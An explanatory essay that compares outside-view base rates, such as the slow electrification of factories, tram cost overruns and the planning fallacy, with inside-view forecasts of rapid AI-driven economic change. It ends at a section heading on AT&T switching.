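# Should the slow spread of past technologies outweigh detailed forecasts of rapid AI progress?

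## What are the outside view and the inside view, and what do they disagree about in AI?

Forecasters who take the inside view work from the details of a case, such as the plan, the people and the remaining steps. Those who take the outside view set most of these details aside and look at what happened in similar cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the two terms, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) also use them when they disagree about how fast AI will change the economy. Some take the outside view and expect the change to take decades, because it did with electricity and computers. Others take the inside view and expect a transformation within years, based on the measured progress of AI systems.

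Kahneman came to the distinction through a project that went badly. In 1976 he was working in Israel on a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making. His team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development. After about a year they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, without discussion, how long they would need to submit a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. Everyone, including Fox, estimated between 18 and 30 months.

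Then Kahneman asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said about 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman asked how their team compared in skills and resources, and Fox said it was slightly below average. The group debated this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took another eight years. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

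Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published the story in 1993 in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, and the web post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the passage. Kahneman later told the story more fully in *Beware the 'inside view'*, adding that Fox was as surprised as everyone else. Fox had known the other teams' history all along, but he had not connected it with his own written estimate of about two years until someone asked.

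The episode illustrates four terms that are central to the AI argument. The team's estimate was an inside view, a forecast made by reasoning through the specific causes and steps of the case. They knew how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken, and the cautious ones probably added a few months. Fox's answer gave them an outside view, a forecast based on what happened in similar past cases, with most details of the present one set aside. Those past cases, here the other curriculum teams, are the reference class. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened within the reference class. Fox gave two base rates, a 40% failure rate and a completion time of seven to ten years for the teams that finished.

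Kahneman says the inside view missed by so much partly because the early chapters were the easy ones, written when commitment was at its peak. He mainly blames events that nobody could have put in the plan, such as divorces, illnesses and crises of coordination with bureaucracies. Each mishap is unlikely, but there are many possible ones. If a project faces twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance of happening, it has about a 36% chance of avoiding them all (0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times). The other teams had run into mishaps too, so their completion times included the delays, even though Fox had not listed any causes. The main attraction of the outside view is that a forecaster can allow for delays without being able to name their causes.

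Kahneman asks forecasters to start with the base rate and then adjust it for the particulars of the case. He calls the base rate a "baseline prediction", the guess to make about a case when one knows only its category. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York would start from the average for women in the city, then guess higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. For the curriculum team, the obvious adjustment made the forecast more pessimistic, because Fox had rated the team below average.

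The reference class in the story came from one man's memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the resulting forecast a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He claims only that, in general, an outside view gives a rough idea of the right range if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly, a condition that matters a great deal for AI.

### From invention to diffusion

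A forecast about a technology can concern any of several events, which may be decades apart, as they were for the barcode.

The invention behind the barcode was a method of printing lines in a pattern that a machine can read. The product was what a business could use, the checkout scanner and the Universal Product Code, a standard code for goods. Adoption is a decision by a person or firm to use the technology, as when a grocer buys scanners or a dairy prints the code on its cartons. Diffusion is the spread of real use through an economy, along with the changes in work, organisations and law that it needs. According to *Upstream, Downstream* (Simcoe and Basker, 2017), the barcode first appeared in 1969, succeeded in groceries and then spread to nearly all retail products, where it let manufacturers and shops track goods along the whole supply chain.

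Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, estimated that early scanners raised a store's labour productivity by about 4.5% in the first few years. That gain was small compared with the fixed cost of installing them, and she concludes that weak profitability held back widespread adoption. Some of the larger effects occurred outside the individual shop. Using data from 1975 to 1992, Basker and Simcoe (2020) found that manufacturers who adopted barcodes grew and registered more trademarks, a sign of a wider range of products, and that imports took a larger share of the market in industries that used barcodes. They also found network effects: barcodes became more attractive as others adopted them. A laboratory test of an early scanner would have revealed little about its profitability or these wider effects.

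The same stages apply to AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from the products built on them ("innovation"), and both from adoption and diffusion. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law, and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides match each stage with the kind of evidence that measures it. The table combines these with the barcode example.

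| Stage | Barcode | AI in legal work | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Printed lines that a machine can read | A new language model | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems |
| Product | Scanners and the Universal Product Code | A legal research tool built on the model | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without the tool |
| Adoption | A grocer buys scanners | A law firm starts using the tool | Surveys of users |
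| Diffusion | Nearly all retail goods carry codes, and supply chains change | Law firms use such tools en masse and rearrange their work around them | Economic indicators |

Capability, meaning what an AI system can do when tested, belongs to the top row. Narayanan's slides illustrate how far that is from the bottom row with the example of the bar exam, which AI can pass even though lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

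### Two questions with different histories

"When will AI be able to do X?" and "When will X change the economy?" are different questions, and much apparent disagreement comes from people answering one while their critics have the other in mind. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. They observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. If one expert predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that performs most economically valuable work at least as well as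 people) by 2030 and another predicts no major impact on labour until 2045, both could be right.

AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on which question they are asked. In a 2023 survey, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. But they also list the gap among the effects of wording, where different descriptions of similar targets produce very different dates, so the 69 years should not be read as the respondents' estimate of how long diffusion takes. The forecasts also changed between surveys. A year earlier, the two medians were 2060 and 2164.

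Different historical records are relevant to AI capability and to economic change. For capability, they include how quickly AI systems have improved on tests, how fast the computing power behind them has grown, and how long earlier research goals took to reach. For economic change, they include the spread of earlier technologies. In American manufacturing, for instance, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Electric motors worked throughout those decades, so the delay is evidence about how long factories took to change, but hardly any evidence about how fast engineers improved the motors.

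A person who argues that AGI must be forty years off because electricity took forty years to spread is confusing the time a technology takes to spread with the time it takes to develop. It is also a mistake to predict how fast AI will spread from test scores alone. A steep rise in scores may be a sound basis for predicting next year's scores, but it contains no information about liability law or how long a hospital takes to replace its records system.

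AI capability and its diffusion can also move at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves very fast inside laboratories while the economy barely changes, so outsiders see little of the progress. In another case, firms adopt modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes a great deal without a dramatic jump in capability. Some consequences don't depend on wide diffusion. A system that is good at attacking computer networks can do serious harm when only a few people have it, which is why the RAND researchers would tie safety measures to capability and labour policy to observed economic change.

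Invention and adoption affect each other, and forecasters disagree about how strongly. Narayanan argues that slow adoption also slows invention, because developers have largely used up what AI can learn from the internet and the next lessons have to come from use in the world. Narayanan's example is self-driving cars, which had to learn that way and took decades. Sarma and colleagues report a contrary possibility, that sufficiently capable systems could help deploy themselves, which would shorten the gap between a capability and its effects.

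### The dispute over AI

The argument about which view suits AI predates current systems. In October 2005, the economist Robin Hanson posted to an internet mailing list a summary of Kahneman's distinction by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (Hanson 2005, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). (They placed trend extrapolation, which extends a measured curve into the future, under the inside view; other writers count it as outside, one of several looser uses of the terms.) Hanson then asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process behind an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. He said that curriculum teams obviously belonged together, but that people who have to construct a reference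 class for AI will tend to choose one that gives the answer they already have in mind. Hanson answered that inside forecasts fail so regularly that even a rough, flawed comparison with past cases usually beats them.

They were arguing about capability. The dispute has since widened to include diffusion, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the rival expectations next to each other. Extending the growth trends of the past decade leads to forecasts for the next one that sound like science fiction. Alternatively AI may prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and at a pace to which societies can adapt. (Narayanan and Kapoor, whose phrase this is, count electricity as normal too, so their version leaves room for very large effects, provided that they come slowly.)

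People who treat decades as the sensible default for AI's spread reason from earlier general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Those technologies spread slowly because firms had to reorganise, regulators had to approve new uses, and somebody had to build the infrastructure. A better AI model does none of this by itself. Kahneman and Lovallo also found that decision makers strongly tend to regard their own problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, so we should expect people to feel that AI is unlike anything before it whether or not it is. On this reasoning, those who predict much faster change should have to explain why the usual delays will not recur.

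Others think that evidence specific to AI is strong enough to outweigh the slow spread of past technologies. AI runs on computers and networks that are already in place, and Anthropic (2025), which develops and sells AI systems, reported that AI reached a rate of adoption in two years that took the internet around five. More importantly, they argue, people had to redesign factories to use electricity, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might plan its own installation and carry out research, including research on better AI. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect abundant cognitive labour from AI to speed up technological development, more so in mathematics and computer science than in fields like drug development that depend on slow experiments. The scenario *AI 2027* uses similar reasoning to describe a rapid transformation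 step by step. If they are right about what AI labour can do, factory electrification, which took decades, is the wrong reference class for AI.

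## When has each kind of forecast proved more accurate?

The outside view has been most accurate when forecasters had many past cases that closely resembled the new one, as with students' coursework, roads and railways. Its record on new technologies is mixed. In 2020 the history of vaccines was a poor guide to when a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive. But the people who best understood the engineering of driverless cars predicted arrival dates that were years too early.

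### Students and their deadlines

Kahneman's curriculum team was a single case, but psychologists have since studied the same mistake in experiments. The mistake, called the planning fallacy, is to believe confidently that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) began with 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer telephoned the students and asked when they would hand in the thesis, and also asked for best-case and worst-case dates.

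On average, the students expected to need 33.9 more days, but they took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they gave as their best estimate. Their worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students met even those. Four students had still not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later. The averages exclude them, and so understate the whole group's delay.

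Students who expected to take longer than others to finish their theses usually did (the correlation was 0.77). They could tell a nearly finished thesis from one with a lot left to do, but about 70% of the students finished later than they predicted.

In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they estimated when they would finish their coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, such as which evening they would type it up. Only 7% were about past experience and 3% about possible problems. When the researchers asked about earlier projects, most students could remember one that had run late. They tended to blame their own lateness on something temporary, more so than when they explained a friend's.

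In the most useful experiment for comparing the two views, 123 students predicted when they would finish a computer exercise that took about an hour. Each had a deadline of one or two weeks, and the computer logged when they finished. The control group just predicted a date. Before predicting, a second group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish this exercise if they followed their usual habit, and described a plausible way that could happen. On average, the control group finished 1.3 days later than predicted, the second group 1.0 days later, and the third group 0.1 days later. In the third group, 60% finished by their predicted date, compared with 29% of the control group.

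Remembering the past made little difference unless students connected it to the task in front of them. Seymour Fox had also failed to connect the history of the other curriculum teams to his own team's work.

However, the third group's predictions were no closer to the truth. They missed by an average of 1.9 days, early or late, compared with 1.8 for the control group. Thinking about the past had removed the optimism, so predictions were too late about as often as too early, but it had not helped people tell in which direction their own predictions were wrong.

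A pure outside view would have been less accurate than the students' unaided guesses. The students reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but this time they finished nearly three days before the one-week deadline and nearly five days before the two-week one. Forecasts that assumed their usual margin would have been about two and a half days too late on average, while the control group's guesses were 1.3 days too early. Buehler and colleagues accept that the students had good reason to expect to beat their record, but say they expected to beat it by too much. In the last experiment of the series, observers who predicted when a student would finish made more use of the student's past, and their predictions were too late.

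The basic finding has held up well. *Backward planning*, a later study of how people predict completion times, cites research that found the same underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. The experiments support correcting for optimism, but they don't show that a base rate alone is the best forecast.

### Pricing a tramline from past overruns

Governments have used the outside view on a much larger scale to set budgets for transport projects. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed the procedure, called reference class forecasting, for the UK Department for Transport, which adopted it in 2004. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) explains how it works.

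The forecaster collects completed projects of the same type and calculates the inflation-adjusted percentage by which each exceeded the budget set when its funder decided to build. Sorting these overruns from smallest to largest gives a distribution. The funder of the new project then chooses how much risk of going over budget to accept. If that risk is 20%, the forecaster finds the percentage overrun that only 20% of past projects exceeded and raises the new estimate by that overrun, which is called an uplift.

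Of the 172 completed road projects in Flyvbjerg's data, 80% overran their estimated costs by 32% or less. A road estimated to cost £100 million therefore needs a budget of £132 million if the funder will accept a 20% risk of exceeding it. Rail projects overran by more, so their estimates need larger increases.

| Accepted risk of going over budget | Uplift for a road | Uplift for a rail project |
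|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

The first recorded use of these uplifts was in October 2004, on a plan for Line 2, a tramline in Edinburgh. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. It multiplied the base cost by 1.57 to get £400 million, the budget that would give an 80% chance of avoiding an overrun. For an even chance, it multiplied by 1.40 to get £357 million, which was still more than the promoter's budget. Arup thought its own figures were probably low too, because the uplifts came from projects at the point of final approval and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage.

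In December 2007, the council approved a final business case in which the main line would now run from the airport to Newhaven, at a cost of £498 million. That included a risk allowance of 15% of construction costs, which the planners believed gave them 90% confidence of staying within budget. They calculated the allowance by listing everything they thought might go wrong, estimating how likely and how costly each event was, and simulating many combinations on a computer. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, compared this allowance with the record of past rail projects, for which 90% confidence required roughly 70%.

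The tram opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and ran only as far as York Place, well short of Newhaven. Its reported cost was about £776 million, which after adjusting for inflation was 52% over the estimate for a longer line. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry (2023) considered this too low, partly because the council had charged some costs to other budgets, and gave £835.7 million as its best estimate. The 52% overrun lies between the uplifts for a 50% and an 80% chance of staying within budget, so it was fairly ordinary for a rail project. The inquiry's figure would place it somewhat higher in the distribution.

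Flyvbjerg had produced the uplifts, so he was not a neutral judge of a project that had set them aside. But the planners' documents show how they justified their lower figure. At one stage they argued that the tram belonged with "standard" civil engineering projects, though the official review had data on only three such projects, all roads. They cut a recommended allowance of 44% to 24% because they had improved their risk management. They also expected their contracts to pass so much risk to the builders that almost no optimism would remain in the estimate by the time they signed.

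Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that the Edinburgh tram project relied solely on an inside view. That is slightly harsh, because the planners had looked at seven other light rail schemes in Britain and Ireland and found no overrun above 25%. But seven cases reveal very little about bad outcomes. If one project in five overruns by more than 57%, a random sample of seven still has about a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of including none of them. Although the seven schemes looked like a closer match for the tram than rail projects in general, Flyvbjerg and Budzier also report that light rail projects are statistically similar to other rail projects, so restricting the comparison to light rail discards useful data. Forecasters with data on dozens of finished railways can check whether a narrower comparison is justified, but this is much harder for someone comparing AI with a handful of earlier technologies.

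The transport record may also make honest detailed forecasts look less accurate than they are. Flyvbjerg attributes overruns partly to sincere optimism and partly to promoters who deliberately understate costs to win funding. Adjusting a forecast for past overruns corrects for both. However, Buehler's students had no funding to win, and their forecasts were still too optimistic.

Budgets became more accurate after Britain adopted reference class forecasting. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) studied 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and that were complete before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, whereas an earlier review for the Treasury had found 38% across 50 large public projects. Britain aimed to keep half its projects within budget, and 62% stayed within it. Park also examined 68 projects in the United States,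 where planners did not use the method. The target there was 70%, and 53% stayed within budget.

The before-and-after comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier figure comes from a different study with a different mix of public works. Of Park's 39 British projects, 35 were roads, which overrun less than railways. Park also had no data on projects that governments cancelled before completion, which would have included many of the worst. The comparison with the United States avoids some of these problems and still favours Britain, but the difference for roads alone was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

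Individual results still varied widely: one British project came in 58% under its estimate and another went 176% over. As with the students, the outside view had corrected the average error but left large errors in individual cases. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* argues that reference class forecasting was inaccurate for one Danish rail project, the Signalling Programme. A single miss is weak evidence against a method that explicitly allows for some chance of a miss, but errors can't average out for a city that builds only one tramline.

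### Tournaments for forecasting world events

Political events are a harder test because they resemble one another less than roads do. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which teams estimated the probability of events around the world. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years.

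The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower scores are better. In the version they used, somebody who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32.

The project gave some volunteers, chosen at random, a training course in using comparison classes (another name for reference classes), along with other advice on probability and bias. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that this training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the four years of the tournament, though it took less than an hour. For the forecaster who scores 0.32, this small gain is about the same as becoming right 82 or 83% of the time, with confidence to match.

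The outside view's share of the gain is less certain. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviewed the research for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. (Daniel Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*.) The Good Judgment Project had asked trained forecasters to label their explanations with the principles they used. Using comparison classes was the only principle with a significant positive correlation with accuracy.

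This is the tournament's most direct evidence for the outside view, but it is a correlation based on forecasters' own reports. Nobody assigned some of them to use comparison classes and others to use, say, the advice on updating. Better forecasters may have been more inclined to look for base rates, or questions with an obvious base rate may have been easier. Chang and colleagues call for research into which parts of the training worked, and on which kinds of problem.

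Kokotajlo also describes Tetlock's earlier study of expert predictions, which ran from 1987 to 2003. Simple extrapolations of the trend in each case were more accurate than the experts, even though the experts knew their subjects well. Kokotajlo treats this as strong support for the outside view, but that requires counting trend extrapolation as an outside-view method, and Tetlock and Mellers have classed it as part of the inside view.

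All three bodies of evidence come from favourable conditions, with past cases to draw on and short horizons. Students have handed in coursework dozens of times, Flyvbjerg's team could collect hundreds of finished transport projects, and many political questions have some usable history, such as how often leaders in a region lose office. The student exercises took days, most of the tournament questions covered between a month and a year, and even the Edinburgh tram opened within seven years of its final business case. Researchers could therefore find out fairly quickly who had been right, and the tournament forecasters could learn from their scores. Kokotajlo points out that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five, ten or twenty. A forecast of how AI will change the economy has a long horizon and few close precedents, so these results are indirect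 evidence about it.

### Three forecasts about new technology

Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view can miss an outcome more extreme than anything in the past, and that the right reference class is harder to find when a project relies on new and unfamiliar technology. He expects the method to help most with projects that are new to the people running them but use well-known technology, such as a city's first tramline.

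Covid-19 vaccines, solar power and driverless cars show how forecasts can go wrong outside those conditions. These cases are famous partly because the errors were so large, so they cannot establish how often either method is more accurate, and three other cases could have made either method look better.

Before 2020 a new vaccine commonly took ten years or more to develop. The usual example of a fast one was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. In April 2020 Stuart Thompson used this history in a *New York Times* article, *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?*, to warn that official hopes of a Covid-19 vaccine in 12 to 18 months were probably too optimistic. The United Kingdom authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than eleven months after scientists published the genome of the virus in January.

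The past development times were accurate, but much of that time was spent waiting. Developers normally finish one stage of trials before they raise money for the next, and they build up production once they know the vaccine works. In 2020 they ran stages in parallel, while governments ordered doses and paid for manufacturing before the results were in. The epidemic also made the trials faster, because a vaccine trial has to wait until enough participants catch the disease, and with Covid-19 spreading widely this took only months. The main Pfizer trial had about 43,000 participants and recorded 170 cases by mid-November, 162 of them in the placebo group.

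A careful forecaster could have known much of this by the spring of 2020. Researchers had studied the spike protein of related coronaviruses after the SARS and MERS outbreaks, so they already had a good idea what to target. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March, and governments were clearly willing to spend whatever was needed. Someone who broke the usual ten years into stages and asked what caused each delay would have seen that money and urgency could remove several of those delays.

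Nobody could have known that the vaccines would work so well. No regulator had licensed a vaccine based on messenger RNA, the technology that Pfizer and Moderna used. CureVac found in 2021 that its own messenger RNA vaccine was only about 48% effective, and withdrew it. An earlier prediction about HIV is another reason for caution. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but forty years later no HIV vaccine had been licensed. The obstacle was biological, and extra money could not remove it. The 12-to-18-month forecast for Covid-19 was reasonable in 2020, but its success also depended on the virus being a fairly easy target.

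The success was in developing Covid-19 vaccines, and their spread followed a different timetable. By the end of 2021, more than half the world's population had received at least one dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one person in ten had.

**Solar power.** Detailed models built by experts underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. Energy researchers use large computer models of the economy and the energy system to study how countries might cut emissions, and these models need assumptions about what each technology will cost. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from such models of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The actual fall was about 15% a year.

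Over ten years, a decline of 2.6% a year would have made solar power 23% cheaper, and a decline of 6% a year would have made it 46% cheaper. The actual decline of 15% a year made it 80% cheaper, which was outside the whole range of expert projections.

Way and colleagues found that simple trend extrapolation did much better. One version assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another, Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. For solar panels, cost has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling. Neither version requires the forecaster to know which manufacturing improvement will come next.

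Many of the models had built-in limits, such as a minimum cost for solar power and a maximum speed at which countries could install it. This was the easiest of the three errors to avoid, because the public record in 2010 already showed that solar power had been getting cheaper since the 1950s. The limits could seem prudent, since every trend stops eventually and an engineer can usually see why the next improvement will be difficult, but solar costs had kept falling through many periods when the next improvement must have looked difficult.

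Other technologies may not get cheaper as solar did. Nuclear power had no comparable record of falling costs, and in some countries it became more expensive to build. Extrapolation worked for solar because the trend was long and the forecasters measured the same quantity they wanted to predict. The trend in panel prices is good evidence about future panel prices, but weaker evidence about how quickly power grids can absorb the panels.

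This case favors the outside view only if extrapolation counts as one. If extrapolation is instead an inside view, then one kind of inside view was more accurate than another. Under either classification, the experts made their forecasts worse by adjusting for reasons to expect a slowdown in a trend that had not slowed.

**Driverless cars.** In the 2010s the people building driverless cars were often the most confident about them. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have a large fleet of fully autonomous cars carrying passengers by 2021. The same year John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

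None of this happened on time. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Ford gave up on Argo AI, the company developing its driverless system, in 2022.

The forecasters treated a good demonstration as nearly a product. A car that handles almost every situation can impress on a test drive, but a driverless taxi service also has to handle the many rare situations. In 1995, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University rode across the United States in a car that steered itself for about 98% of the 2,849 miles, while people worked the accelerator and brakes. Someone who used that trip as a reference case in 2012 would have known that, seventeen years later, nobody could yet buy a ride in a driverless car.

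A forecaster could also have calculated how much driving it would take to prove that the cars were safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did this in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), published the same year as Ford's and Lyft's predictions. Given the American death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

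Waymo has now covered almost that distance. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Fortune*, November 2026, "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..."). In mid-November the cars were giving over half a million rides a week on city streets, but none on freeways. California had barred them from freeways on 11 November because several had driven into a construction closure, and Waymo then suspended its driverless freeway rides across the country.

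Driverless cars now give half a million rides a week, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the missed deadlines that they would never work. The engineers were right that the cars were possible but wrong about when they would arrive. By 2016, they could have known from Kalra and Paddock's calculation that proving safety would take hundreds of millions of miles. That calculation didn't show when the cars would be good enough to start driving those miles without anyone at the wheel, and the 1995 trip gave only a reason to expect a long wait.

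## How long did earlier technologies take to spread, and why?

Most major technologies of the past two centuries took decades to spread, largely because users had to replace equipment, learn new skills and reorganise their work. The best-known example is the electrification of American factories. The first electric factory motor ran in about 1883, but electricity did not drive half of factory machinery until about 1918, and manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s.

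The economic historian Paul David made electricity a famous example of slow adoption in a short 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. (A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity.) Economists at the time were puzzled that American firms had bought so many computers while productivity grew so slowly. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have been just as puzzled about electricity. Edison's lamp dated from 1879 and his first central power stations from 1881, so both were about twenty years old in 1900, as the microprocessor was in 1990. Yet only 3% of homes had electric lighting by then, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery (Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

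### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a typical factory in the 1880s had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if workers were using only a few machines, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

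The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. Such motors were easy to install because they changed only the power source of a system that everyone already understood, but the factory worked much as before.

During the 1890s some manufacturers switched to "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors in about 40 shops, and each shop could shut down its own machines when it didn't need them. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving reduced total costs by less than 1%.

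The large gains came from "unit drive", which put a separate motor on each machine. Without shafts overhead, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order they were used, move heavy parts by crane and extend a building without redesigning its power system. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Satisfied owners were probably the most likely to send in reports, but Devine also concludes that extra output mattered far more to manufacturers than energy savings.

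Engineers were already debating unit drive in 1895. By 1904 most observers expected it to prevail for nearly all large machine tools, but it became the most common method only during the late 1910s and the 1920s. The table combines Devine's figures for electric power with the productivity indexes he reproduces (1879 = 100).

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
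|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the next decade. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the cause was probably common to most of manufacturing.

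Electricity was one of several such causes. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's article, he could statistically link about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity across industries. David and Wright add that war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and that hourly wages in industry after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour better just as the new factories made it possible. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois suggests that the gains of the 1920s owed more to America's tolerance for creative destruction than to any particular technology. The evidence that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity is much firmer than any estimate of how much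 of the boom electricity caused.

### The S-shaped curve

The share of firms or households that use a new technology often follows an S-shape over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The usual mathematical description is the logistic curve. Let F be the share that already uses the technology. If non-users take it up faster when there are more users to learn from, F grows each year by roughly

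r × F × (1 − F)

where r is the growth rate at the very beginning, when almost everyone is still a non-user.

To find how long the spread takes, it helps to work with the ratio of users to non-users, F/(1 − F). On a logistic curve this ratio grows at the constant rate r, so after t years it has multiplied by e^(rt). When 10% use the technology, there is one user for every nine non-users, a ratio of 1/9. When 90% use it, the ratio is 9, which is 81 times as large. The time from 10% to 90% is therefore the t for which e^(rt) = 81, or

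t = ln(81) / r ≈ 4.39 / r

With r = 0.15, the number of users initially grows by about 16% a year, and adoption takes about 29 years to rise from 10% to 90%. With r = 0.6, initial growth is about 82% a year, and the same rise takes about 7 years.

Ausubel and Marchetti fitted a model of this type to Devine's data on factory power. Electricity's share of factory drive rose from 5% in 1899 to 78% in 1929, which implies a growth rate, r, of about 0.14, and so about 31 years to go from 10% to 90%. But r fell from about 0.18 in the first decade to about 0.12 in the next two. A forecaster who had fitted the curve to the years 1899 to 1909 would have predicted a share of 93% in 1929, rather than the actual 78%.

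The curve also helps to explain why the productivity gains arrived late. Suppose each factory cuts its costs by 30% when it converts. On a logistic curve, factories convert fastest when half have already converted, so that is when average costs fall fastest in absolute terms. The percentage fall peaks slightly later, when about 54% have converted, because costs are lower by then. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) argues that, in general, a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most only after it has passed the halfway mark. American factories passed that mark just before the boom of the 1920s.

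A logistic curve describes what share of people or firms have adopted a technology, a figure that cannot exceed 100%, but it works less well for how much they use it. A household with a telephone counts as one adopter whether it makes one call a month or a hundred. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow the logistic pattern once the data include intensity of use.

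### Automatic switching at AT&T

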